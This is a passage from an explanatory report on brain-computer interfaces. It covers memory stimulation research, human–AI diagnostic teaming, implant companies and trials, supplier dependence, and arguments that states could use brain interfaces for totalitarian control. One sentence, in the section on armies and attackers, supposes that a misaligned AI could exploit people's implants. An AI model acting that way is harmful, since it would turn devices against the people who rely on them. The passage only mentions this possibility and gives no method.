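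The benefit again went mainly to people with poor memories. Patients who normally recalled less than about 30% of the words improved by 21.5%, and the others by 2.8%, though the true effect for the others could be anywhere from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 10%. Luck might explain part of the difference, because patients who happened to do badly on the baseline lists would tend to do better on the next ones anyway. But the random sessions showed no clear link between a low baseline and a large gain, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

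This method may also help healthy people less, because it only corrects lapses and can't raise people above their own best performance. Suppose someone remembers 50% of words when their brain is in a good state for learning and 20% when it isn't. If they are in the bad state half the time, they remember 35% overall, and a perfect device would raise that to 50%. Someone who is in the bad state only a tenth of the time already remembers 47%, so the same device would add three points.

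Implanted stimulation can also make memory worse. Mohan and Jacobs (2024), in *Why does invasive brain stimulation sometimes improve memory and sometimes impair it?*, list twelve studies that found improvement and nine that found impairment. Two of these studies applied the same frequency to the same bundles of nerve fibres and got opposite results. In another, stimulating the hippocampus made patients better at remembering which items went together but worse at remembering the items themselves. The effects can also depend on the material being remembered. Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, found that stimulation improved memory for objects but not for scenes.

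### Magnetic stimulation of healthy volunteers

The best evidence that stimulation can improve memory in healthy people comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which needs no surgery. A coil on the scalp produces a magnetic field that makes neurons near the surface of the brain fire. The hippocampus is too deep to reach directly, so researchers stimulate a part of the surface closely connected to it, usually on the left side towards the back of the head.

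*A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory* (Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies with 1,009 participants. The average effect on memory for events was 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person would do better after stimulation than about 67% of people who had none, instead of 50%. The effect was similar in healthy young adults and people with memory disorders, an important difference from the implant studies. The average effect on attention, language and other abilities was almost zero.

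The true effect is probably smaller. The average study measured memory in only 23 people, and a standard test suggested that small studies with negative results were missing from the literature. Badillo Goicoechea and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive evidence of publication bias, partly because their main findings held when they removed extreme results. But that check doesn't correct for unpublished results. The senior researcher, Joel Voss, also led the 2014 experiment that introduced the method, and he helped choose which studies to include.

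Even at face value, 0.44 standard deviations is a modest improvement in one ability, and the studies didn't test whether the improvement would last for months or years. A person who wants to remember a list can often do better by writing it down. Remembering has an advantage over notes when someone, such as a scientist or a general, needs to combine facts without knowing in advance which ones matter. But no study in the meta-analysis tested whether stimulation makes people better at this kind of thinking.

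### Why writing is harder than reading

Decoders have improved quickly partly because engineers don't have to understand the brain to build them. A neural network can learn from recordings, as T15's does from the sentences he confirms. To learn to write into the brain by the same method, engineers would have to try many patterns of current on a living person and find out what each one did. In the experiment with five categories, patients completed an average of 112 trials each, and the researchers say that more would have tired them too much.

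Scientists also don't know what to write into the brain. According to *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, they understand fairly well how the hippocampus represents places and times, because a position needs only two numbers and a time needs one. How neurons represent objects, which can differ in almost unlimited ways, is much less clear. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (2024), the philosopher Emma Gordon and the neuroscientist Anil Seth contrast this gap in knowledge with space flight, which was a huge engineering problem but rested on physics people already understood. They add that thinking also involves chemical signals and cells other than neurons, so even perfect control of neurons' firing might not be enough.

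The tools are also crude. An electrode's current affects whatever is nearby, including cells unrelated to the intended message. Small differences in position can matter a great deal. Mohan and Jacobs describe a patient who recalled high school when doctors stimulated one spot, but not when they stimulated any of the spots around it. Electrodes can also shift after surgery, damage the tissue around them and cause inflammation.

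A stimulation pattern that works in one person may fail in another. Stimulating similar places on the surface of the brain made one patient produce sounds involuntarily and left another briefly unable to speak. In the study of word lists, patients improved more when the stimulated spot was strongly connected to the regions people use to memorise words. A model that included those connections, the timing of the stimulation and the patient's baseline memory explained only about 28% of the variation in results. A company selling memory implants would therefore have to tune each one to its owner, and some buyers' memories might get worse.

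The senses are easier to enhance. The brain adapts surprisingly well to unnatural signals from a device, and Gordon and Seth describe perceptual systems as close to "plug and play". An implant might give someone a sense of compass direction long before it could give them an understanding of calculus. But a phone can already show compass direction, so the new sense would be an advantage only where looking at a screen was too slow or distracting.

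Gordon and Seth are also sceptical about the grander hopes for enhancement. Holding two conversations at once would probably require reorganising the whole brain and perhaps the body. People also do some of their thinking by speaking and writing, so a device that skipped those steps could remove part of the thought. They expect the first enhancement devices to do fairly ordinary things, such as controlling phone apps.

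### Adding capacity outside the brain

If improving the brain itself is so difficult, perhaps engineers could add processing power from outside. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares this approach with replacing parts of the brain. Replacement parts must fit inside the skull, whereas an external add-on could keep growing. The add-on could be a computer or brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

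The paper then argues that a computer add-on has its own limit. The combined capacity of the brain (Φ) and the computer (*C*) can be as large as anyone likes. But for a decision to be the person's own, Kitamura assumes that the brain itself must do the processing that makes consent valid, and the brain can't exchange information with the computer faster than Φ allows. The amount a person can really consent to therefore has a ceiling that depends only on Φ. In the model, AI ability grows exponentially and eventually passes any fixed ceiling. If it doubled every year, a ceiling ten times higher would delay this by only 3.3 years. Organoids would raise Φ itself, but Kitamura thinks a large mass of new brain tissue might change who the person is.

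This is a theoretical argument with no experiment behind it, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about consent. But patients who trust their surgeon consent to operations they couldn't perform or even follow. The conclusion also offers little protection to other people. Someone who wanted power and didn't care whether each decision was truly their own could get the benefit of all of *C* by letting the computer do everything, whether through a brain-computer interface or a laptop.

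### Connecting people to each other

Groups might become more capable even if individuals don't. The best-known experiment is *BrainNet* (2019), in which a team led from the University of Washington connected people in groups of three to play a simple version of Tetris. Two senders could see both the falling block and the gap it had to fill. The receiver couldn't see the gap but had to decide whether to turn the block. Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which light it was. A magnetic coil then made the receiver see a flash of light for yes and nothing for no. The five groups chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

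A choice between two options that is right 81% of the time conveys about 0.3 bits, according to the formula for information transfer rate. The sender could have conveyed almost a full bit, and sooner, by saying "yes" or "no" aloud. The experiment showed that the connection was possible, but it gave the players no new ability.

Research on group decisions is more promising. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (2017), Valeriani, Cinel and Poli showed people crowded pictures for a fraction of a second and asked whether each picture contained a target. They used scalp recordings and response times to estimate each person's confidence, then gave confident people's votes more weight. Groups that voted this way were more accurate than groups of the same size whose votes counted equally.

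The possible gain depends on how much the members differ. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time on a given picture and two others are right 60% of the time. A majority vote will be right about 79% of the time if their errors are independent, while a group that knew to trust the best person would be right 90% of the time. This difference could matter for people watching radar screens or security cameras. But the members can also say how sure they are, so the brain signal helps only if it shows their confidence sooner or more accurately than their answers do. Recording the signal needs no surgery, and anyone could buy the equipment.

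### People working with AI on a screen

Studies of people using AI through a screen are relevant to any kind of merging because they show what people add to a machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to make the result worse when the AI was better.

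Those experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used AI much weaker than today's. Later trials with doctors found a similar problem. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial by an overlapping team, 92 doctors decided how to manage a patient's care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level it reached alone. Neither trial found that doctors using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

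The gap between AI and doctors has since widened. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from American emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

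Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that the doctors were generalists who worked alone, while a hospital would usually send such cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation can't show whether patients would be healthier. Still, these scores can be used to estimate how good a doctor's judgement would have to be to improve on the AI's.

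If a doctor diagnosed 100 difficult cases, then saw the AI's diagnosis for each and decided which to accept, the AI would be wrong and the doctor right in about 6 cases (17 × 0.36), assuming their errors were independent. The AI would be right and the doctor wrong in about 53 (83 × 0.64). A doctor who always chose correctly between the two diagnoses would get 89 cases right, compared with 83 for the AI alone. But a doctor who corrected the AI in all 6 cases and wrongly overruled it in 7 of the 53 would get fewer right than the AI alone. To improve on the AI's results, doctors would have to be nearly nine times as likely to overrule it when they were right as when they were wrong. For the emergency cases, where the gap between the AI and doctors is smaller, the figure is between four and five.

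In practice the 6 cases might be fewer, because a case that is too hard for the AI is likely to be hard for a generalist too. On the other hand, doctors in a real hospital can help in two ways without a brain implant. They can examine the patient and notice something that nobody wrote down, whereas in the simulation both sides had the same sources of information. They can also find out what the patient wants, which matters when the best treatment for the disease would ruin the patient's life.

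A faster connection would deliver the AI's diagnosis sooner, but the doctor would still have to judge whether to believe it. People with implants who are worse than the AI at a task would therefore tend to make the joint result worse than the AI's alone, or at best match it by accepting whatever the AI recommends.

### Testing a more powerful interface

None of these experiments rules out that an interface with far greater capacity would do better. The patients with memory implants used crude devices for a few days at most, and someone who used a good one for years might adapt to it. In the medical trials, doctors read the AI's advice as text. Nobody knows how to build a device that sends detailed information into the brain, but one might let a doctor see a scan as an experienced radiologist does, which could make the doctor better at judging when the AI is wrong.

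A fair test would give the same difficult cases to the AI alone, to doctors using it through a screen and to doctors using it through an implant. The difference between the two groups of doctors' scores would measure what the implant added. A tie between the implant group and the AI would be hard to interpret, because doctors who accepted every diagnosis the device gave them would also match the AI's 83%. Researchers could check for this by planting errors in the AI's advice and counting how many each group of doctors caught.

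## Implant trials and companies: who has the devices and who controls them

Researchers can't run that test yet because hardly any healthy people have implants. Perhaps a few hundred people have ever had a device in their heads that reads their intentions, and with one known exception, they were all patients.

### Trials in North America and Britain

Neuralink has more than thirty participants, all with serious conditions such as ALS or a spinal cord injury. Seven paralysed patients had their surgery in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Before Noland Arbaugh became the company's first participant, he used a computer with a stick held in his mouth. "I just draw in resources," he told Vance, "and give nothing out." Moving a cursor by thought changes his life, although it only gives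 him something most people already have.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which it called the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial provides the main evidence for a later application to sell a device, though Silverman stresses that success would not automatically bring permission. LINK will follow people with severe paralysis from ALS for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). Neuralink might apply to sell the device using earlier results. Enrolment has opened, but the company has not disclosed how many people it wants to recruit, according to Faisal's *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial* (2026).

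The number of trial participants matters a great deal for healthy buyers, who have less reason than patients to accept the risks of surgery. If a complication affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that *n* users all escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 30 users and a *p* of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. So even if none of the first 30 participants had suffered a particular complication, it could still affect almost one user in ten. By the same standard, ruling out a rate above 1% requires about 300 participants without the complication, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% requires about 3,000.

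Three other American companies have put devices into people. Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein in the neck to a large vein beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. Ten people received its device in two early trials, in Australia and the United States. Paradromics won FDA approval in November 2025 for a long-term trial starting with two participants. The Michigan woman who phoned her grandchildren is one of its first users. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the brain. In 2025, the FDA allowed doctors to leave the film in place for up to 30 days. Most recipients were undergoing brain surgery for another reason.

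| Company | Where the electrodes sit | People | Regulatory position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Inside the cortex | More than 30 by November 2026 | US pivotal trial approved |
| Synchron | In a vein | 10 in two early trials | Early trials finished |
| Paradromics | Inside the cortex | First long-term users in 2026 | Early US trial |
| Precision Neuroscience | On the brain's surface | 37 by April 2025, all temporary | US clearance for up to 30 days |
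| Neuracle | Outside the brain's protective membrane | 36 in trials, then 14 customers by December 2026 | On sale in China |

### The first implant on sale

China approved Neuracle's NEO device on 13 March 2026. It was the first implantable BCI that any country had cleared for doctors to prescribe commercially, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). A man who had lost the use of his hands in a car accident ten years earlier received the first commercial implant on 13 July. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026) reports 14 commercial operations by 5 December. By then, about 120 people in China had lived with some kind of BCI implant for more than a month.

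NEO is a modest device with eight electrodes, according to The Next Web. They rest on the dura, the tough membrane that covers the brain. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that when the patient thinks about moving a hand, the system detects the brain activity and a powered glove moves the fingers. A choice between opening and closing the hand conveys at most one bit. BCI researcher Avinash Singh suggests in MIT Technology Review's *China has approved the world’s first invasive brain-computer chip* (2026) that the relatively gentle design may explain the fast approval. If other regulators reason the same way, the first devices to reach the market will tend to be those that offer the least to a healthy person.

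NEO is approved only for people aged 18 to 60 whose spinal injury has paralysed all four limbs but left some movement in the arms, so a healthy person couldn't get it. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that all 32 patients in the main trial could grasp better. It also reports that 81.3%, which would be 26 of the 32, had significantly better use of their arms and hands a year after surgery, even without the glove.

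Neither figure comes with a comparison to patients who trained as hard without an implant. One participant, surnamed Dong, practised for at least six hours a day, and practice alone may account for part of his recovery. But doctors have since removed his device, and he can still write his name, supporting his right hand with his left. The implant was a temporary treatment for Dong, so he no longer needs Neuracle, unlike someone who can communicate only while a decoder is running.

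Other Chinese companies are building more ambitious devices. StairMed told the Global Times that three patients with severe paralysis could control a cursor smoothly, and that one of them now makes phone calls for an online retailer's logistics operation (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*). NeuroXess's device, whose electrodes go under the dura, entered a fast-track review in July (Qi, 2026, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). In October, regulators approved an implant that stimulates the brainstem to provide a sense of hearing, which People's Daily calls the country's first product of its kind. This implant sends signals into the nervous system, but like the others it is for patients.

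Chinese hospitals can start a human study of an implant on their own authority. According to Kovalev (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces in China*, the hospitals must still review laboratory and animal tests, but since May 2026 they have only had to notify the national health authority, which can stop a study later. In the United States, the FDA reviews the same evidence before anyone operates. The Chinese system should produce results sooner, but it relies more on each hospital's judgement.

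### What an implant costs

People in trials generally receive their devices free. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Neuralink had told investors it hoped to perform 20,000 operations a year by 2031, which would bring in a billion dollars a year at an assumed $50,000 each. The plan assumes that insurers or health services will pay, which they do for treatments but generally not for enhancements.

In China, NEO had an insurance billing code nine days after its approval, according to Kovalev, but the code only lets providers submit claims. Reports of "insurance coverage" can also suggest broader coverage than exists. One policy from PICC, a large Chinese insurer, covers accidents connected with implant surgery, and Yicai Global's *China's Invasive BCI Surgery Receives Insurance Coverage for First Time* (2026) describes commercial insurance in this field as still exploratory.

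### The Grok demonstration

At the end of October 2026, Neuralink showed Kenneth Shock handing a task to an AI agent through his implant. Shock has had ALS for seven years and can no longer speak. In September, he had used the implant to tell his partner "I love you". He started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026).

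For the October demonstration, several engineers moved into Shock's home and built eight new features in 72 hours. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026). Shock imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" and then the task he wanted done. The decoder turned this into a command, and an agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company SpaceX, took control of the computer and opened YouTube. Another feature turned his decoded words into synthetic speech on an iPhone call, and he phoned his wife for the first time in seven years. He also entered text in ordinary apps without a keyboard, according to Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*.

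Grok ran on a computer and received an instruction as it would from someone typing. Shock saw the result on a screen, and nothing passed from Grok into his brain. Yet 凤凰网 announced that Musk had connected Grok directly to a human brain, and *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (Гоменюк, 2026) described the chatbot as built into the interface.

The demonstration shows that an agent can make an implant much more useful to a patient. 凤凰网 explains that a person using a cursor may need dozens or even hundreds of small steps to finish a task and has to watch the screen throughout. A task of 60 clicks at two seconds each would take two minutes, whereas an eight-word instruction would take about six seconds at the speed of Neuralink's fastest speech user. A healthy person could say the same words in about three seconds. The agent therefore brings Shock almost level with everyone else,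 but it gives healthy people no reason to want an implant like his.

Neuralink chose what to film, and opening YouTube is an easy task, so the agent's reliability remains unknown. A convincing test would count how often the agent did what Shock wanted over hundreds of varied requests, and how often it activated when he hadn't meant to call it. People often rehearse sentences in their heads, so a system that responds to imagined speech needs a reliable way to tell a command from a passing thought. A wake phrase is a sensible solution, and Stanford researchers tested something similar in 2025, with a decoder that ignored a person's inner speech until they imagined a password.

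Mistakes also matter more once an agent acts on them. At the 5.8% word error rate that Neuralink reported that week, an eight-word instruction would have a 38% chance of containing at least one error if errors fell at random. A good AI model, like a human listener, can usually guess what a garbled sentence meant, but an agent that guessed wrong might send the money to the wrong person before anyone noticed. The user can guard against this by confirming the instruction first, as Shock did in September, but that takes back some of the time saved.

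This was not the first link between an implant and a commercial AI model. In 2024, Synchron used OpenAI's models to suggest replies that a man with ALS could choose from with his implant. Grok later operated the computer by itself, which was an advance in the AI agent, not the implant.

### Companies that want healthy customers

Neuralink has not offered implants to healthy people, but it plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the device has proved consistently safe in patients, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. Neuralink is also trying to simplify the surgery. Surgeons used to cut the dura open before the robot inserted the threads, but the robot can now push slightly thicker needles through it. Surgeons in Canada first tried this on a patient in May 2026, according to ALS News Today's *Neuralink tests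 brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact*. Musk has said he wants the operation to become almost entirely automated. That would make it cheaper and perhaps safer, which would matter more to healthy customers than a slightly faster data rate.

Merge Labs hopes to avoid brain electrodes. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million, and OpenAI was the largest investor. Its founders include Mikhail Shapiro, whose laboratory at the California Institute of Technology engineers proteins that make cells visible to ultrasound. In principle, a scanner outside the brain could detect activity in neurons carrying these proteins. If getting the proteins into neurons requires gene therapy, a device without an implant might still involve a lasting change to the brain. At its launch, Merge had research goals but no product. It said that interfaces would need to improve by several orders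 of magnitude in both bandwidth and the amount of brain they cover.

Subsense, a Californian company that announced its plans in 2025 with $17 million in funding, wants to deliver nanoparticles through the nose. The particles would settle among the neurons, and a wearable device would use them to read and stimulate activity. For this to work, the particles have to reach the right places, stay there, respond strongly enough and do no harm over many years. Gestala, in Chengdu, is developing an ultrasound device that needs no implant, and the company has raised $85 million, according to Kovalev.

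Kovalev counts about $1.08 billion raised by Chinese BCI companies in the first half of 2026, and $932 million by American start-ups from January to mid-November. These sums are large for companies without products, but most of the money went to medical devices, and it is evidence of what investors hope for. *China’s Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026) suggests that lasting benefit to patients may be the hardest thing for the companies to demonstrate, and that moving a cursor may not be what someone with a severe spinal injury wants most.

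### The healthy man who had an implant

There is no documented case of a healthy person receiving a brain implant to become more capable. The closest case is that of Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist who had spent decades developing electrodes for paralysed people. In 2014, he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own brain. He wanted recordings from someone who could still speak, so he could match the brain signals to words.

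Kennedy woke from surgery unable to talk properly, according to a 2016 profile in *Wired*. His speech came back, and after a further operation to install the electronics he recorded himself for some weeks. Then the wound failed to close and doctors had to take the electronics out. He got the implant for research, and it gave him no new ability. This is a single case from an unusual operation, but it shows that a healthy person who gets an implant risks losing abilities such as speech.

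Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, is sometimes described as the first enhanced human. In 2002, surgeons put an array of electrodes into a nerve in his arm, not into his brain, and he used it to control a robotic hand. Arbaugh may come closest in spirit to an enhanced human, since he told Vance he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, but he was paralysed from the neck down.

Many healthy people wear headbands that record brain activity through the scalp, and Yicai Global reports that at least several hundred thousand patients in China use BCIs that need no surgery. Such devices have low measured data rates, so they are unlikely to give their owners power over anyone.

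### When one owner supplies every part

Shock depends on Neuralink for his implant and decoder, and on another Musk company for the agent that acts for him. OpenAI could end up in a position similar to Musk's, because it is the largest investor in Merge Labs and makes the models that a Merge device might use.

A company that owned both the decoder and the AI agent could record what users ask for, favour its own products when the agent shops on their behalf, or charge more for a service they can't do without. Companies that provide AI through a screen could do the same, but a laptop user who objects can switch to another company's model within minutes. Someone whose decoder works only with one company's agent would need that company's permission to switch, or another operation.

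This kind of lock-in is a commercial choice. A decoder can send its output, such as text or cursor movements, to any computer, and in 2025 Apple announced a standard way for BCIs to control its devices, which Synchron adopted. A user of such a system could keep the implant and change the AI. Replacing the decoder is harder because it requires access to the raw signals, which the manufacturer may regard as its own, and the new decoder has to learn from recordings of the user's brain.

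Arbaugh learned early how much the decoder matters. In the weeks after his surgery, many of the threads slipped out of his brain and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink's engineers changed the software to make better use of the remaining electrodes, and he went on to beat his earlier scores. The company served him well, but if it had stopped supporting his implant, he could hardly have switched to a competitor.

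In China, the state is also becoming an owner. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* reports that one Beijing fund has set aside a billion yuan for BCIs and other "future industries", and that a national fund with a 20-year life has reached preliminary agreements to invest in them. Long-term state investors may be less likely to abandon a struggling company and its users, but they also give the government some influence over devices implanted in its citizens.

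### When the supplier disappears

Second Sight, a Californian company, sold a retinal implant called Argus II to blind people for about $150,000, not counting surgery. A small processor worn on the body linked a camera to 60 electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people around the world had one of the company's devices. Second Sight stopped making Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the next year, when it nearly went bankrupt.

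In a 2022 investigation for *IEEE Spectrum*, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described what happened to the users. When Jeroen Perk, a Dutch patient, broke his processor in 2020, the company couldn't repair it. He had no artificial sight until he found a replacement through people who still had spare equipment. Another patient, Ross Doerr, needed an MRI brain scan but couldn't get the required safety information from the company. The patients' eye implants might have kept working for years, but they were useless without the external parts and someone to service them.

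Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, lost a working implant after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She had received the device in a trial. It warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication in time, and she came to feel that she and the device were one. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it, but she had it removed, much against her wishes. Years later, she was still grieving for it, according to a 2023 paper by the ethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues.

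These are medical cases, and a healthy user who lost an enhancement could usually still rely on ordinary abilities, a keyboard and a screen. Leggett's attachment to her implant suggests that the loss might still be distressing. Someone who had used a memory implant since childhood might also have a weaker unaided memory than someone who had never had one.

Nobody has documented a brain implant user gaining power over other people through the device. The gains that companies and doctors report are making phone calls, playing games, holding a job in logistics and gripping a cup. Some users have already lost their sight or their warning of a seizure because they depended on a supplier. These cases are weak evidence about healthy people, since patients start from a severe disadvantage.

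The more an implant enhanced its users, the more they would probably depend on its maker. They could stop using one that gave them only a small advantage, but one that made them far more capable than everyone else would be very hard to give up, and its maker could threaten to slow it down, alter it or switch it off. If thousands of officials and executives relied on the same company in this way, its chief executive might be more powerful than any of them, even without an implant.

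## Studies of armies, states and attackers acting through brain interfaces

Governments, armies and criminals could exploit people's implants, just as suppliers could. So could a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it serves. Enhanced people would then be instruments or victims, and the danger to everyone else would come from whoever controlled them.

### Rafferty's argument about totalitarianism

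Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces are an existential risk factor. An existential risk threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and a risk factor makes such a disaster more likely. The disaster he has in mind is totalitarian rule that covers the world and never ends. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dictatorships often fall to people inside the country, and ordinary surveillance can't expose an official who keeps his doubts to himself.
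2. A device that reads the brain could reveal those doubts before he shares them with anybody.
3. A device that writes to the brain could cause pain whenever a disloyal thought occurred, suppress the anger behind it, or make people feel affection for the state.
4. A regime that did both would be safe from its own citizens, and nuclear weapons would protect it from other countries. This gives ordinary dictators a reason to become totalitarian.
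5. Democracies would still collapse from time to time. If dictatorships never did, free countries would disappear one by one.

George Orwell thought that a totalitarian state would be secure only if totalitarianism covered the whole world, because its citizens would otherwise envy people in freer countries. Rafferty thinks brain control would remove that weakness, so a single country could stay totalitarian indefinitely.

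The fifth step depends on the yearly chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship (*a*) and the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy (*b*). In the long run, the share of countries under dictatorship settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1% and *b* is 2%, that share is a third. If brain control cuts *b* to 0.1%, the share rises to 91%, and if *b* is zero, it eventually reaches 100%. This could take a long time, since 37% of today's democracies would still be democracies after a century.

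Rafferty assumes that *a* stays the same. A commenter on an earlier online draft objected that free societies could use the technology to protect themselves. For example, soldiers and police might swear to uphold the constitution and let inspectors check their brains to see whether they meant it. If *a* also fell to nearly zero, the world would keep roughly the mix of governments it had when the technology arrived.

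### Rafferty's probability estimates

In the draft, Rafferty estimated the risk for the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities. He left them out of the journal version.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies develop and popularise BCIs powerful enough for this | 70% | 85% | Surveys of researchers |
| Some government uses them to control its population | 30% | 70% | Incentives and the number of authoritarian states |
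| This kind of rule spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% | Judgement about war, trade and politics |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% | Judgement |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% | Judgement |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% | |

For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk over the same period at about 0.1% for nuclear war and 10% for AI. The economist Bryan Caplan had estimated a 5% chance of lasting global totalitarianism arising within a thousand years, or about 0.5% a century. Rafferty concluded that BCIs would nearly double that risk on his cautious figures and multiply it by eleven on the others. But Caplan had already said that brain scanning could help dictators stay in power, so his 0.5% may include some of the danger that Rafferty treats as new.

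Rafferty based the 70% figure partly on a survey in which AI researchers gave general AI a 50% chance of being built by 2100. He assumed that BCIs capable of mind control would be easier to build than general AI. He also cited a survey in which 86% of BCI researchers expected a device for healthy users to be on sale within ten years. Headbands that record brain activity are now on sale, but they are no use for finding dissidents, so we can infer little from that forecast about the device his argument depends on.

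The same commenter thought general AI would probably come first, because engineers can test software much faster than they can experiment on living brains. Progress since then supports this. AI agents can operate a computer for hours, while the best memory implants help some patients remember a few more words. If the 70% were 7%, the cautious total would fall to 0.085%, slightly below Ord's figure for nuclear war. The commenter also thought Rafferty's 5% for worldwide spread was too low, since one state might outgrow the rest economically without conquering anyone. Rafferty was only moderately confident that his totals were right to within a factor of ten.

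### Whether a state could read and control its citizens

Existing decoders depend on the user's cooperation. T15's system learns from sentences that he tries to say and then confirms, and a dissident would do neither. Researchers can decode some inner speech, but that work also relied on willing participants who helped train the decoder. Political attitudes are probably harder to decode than words because brains differ in how they represent complex ideas.

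Even an accurate detector would flag many loyal people. Suppose a country of 100 million has 100,000 dissidents, and the detector classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would catch 99,000 dissidents but also flag 999,000 loyal people, so only about 9% of those flagged would be dissidents. A brutal regime might accept this, but punishing a million loyal citizens could create the opposition it was trying to prevent. The detector might also frighten people into obedience even if it didn't work, though a fake one could do the same.

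Controlling feelings would be harder still. Rafferty writes that finely honed devices can already attach emotions to particular concepts. Stimulation can provoke fear or pain, but the memory experiments show that its effects are unpredictable even when doctors tune it for one patient. Making someone love a particular leader would require knowing how that person's brain represents him. Causing pain is much simpler, so a regime might use it to punish people flagged by a crude detector. Another commenter suggested that people might learn to think forbidden thoughts in ways the software missed, although the software could adapt.

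Surgery is another obstacle. Rafferty's draft counted a government as having control if it reached about 20% of the population, which would mean ten million operations in a country of 50 million. At the 20,000 a year that Neuralink hopes to perform by 2031, they would take 500 years. A device that needed no surgery would remove this obstacle, but people could take it off when nobody was watching.

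A ruler might need to implant only the elite, far fewer people than Rafferty supposes. One commenter could think of no successful revolt against a dictatorship without defections from the elite, and described the fall of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 as largely a coup by his own security services. Implanting 5,000 generals, ministers and guards would take only three months at the rate Neuralink hopes to reach. This seems the most plausible version of Rafferty's argument. The people with implants would be the first victims, and the ruler would endanger everyone else because nobody close to him could turn against him.

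A dictator would still have to trust the engineers who ran the system, since they could use it to replace him. He would also die eventually, and his successor might want something different. Rafferty suggests that dictators could alter their heirs' brains to keep them loyal, but even a loyal heir could interpret a dead dictator's wishes in many ways.

A ruler with obedient AI-controlled weapons would have less need for loyal generals, and AI could find many dissidents from messages and camera footage, without brain data. Brain interfaces would therefore help a ruler most in a fairly narrow case, where the ruler still depends on human officials and has no easier way to ensure their loyalty.

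Rafferty considers several defences, including bans, social stigma and encouraging companies to make external devices that only read brain activity. He also suggests that an electromagnetic pulse could disable the implants and free their users, because nobody could wear the necessary shielding. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) disagree. They think a helmet or mask might shield a soldier's device from jamming, though it would be heavy and restrict vision. A pulse would also damage hospitals and any medical implants nearby.

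Some commenters thought the same technology could make arms treaties easier to enforce, because reliable lie detection would let national leaders prove to one another that they had no secret weapons programme. Both this hope and Rafferty's fear depend on a mind-reading device that nobody has built.

### What armies have sought and achieved

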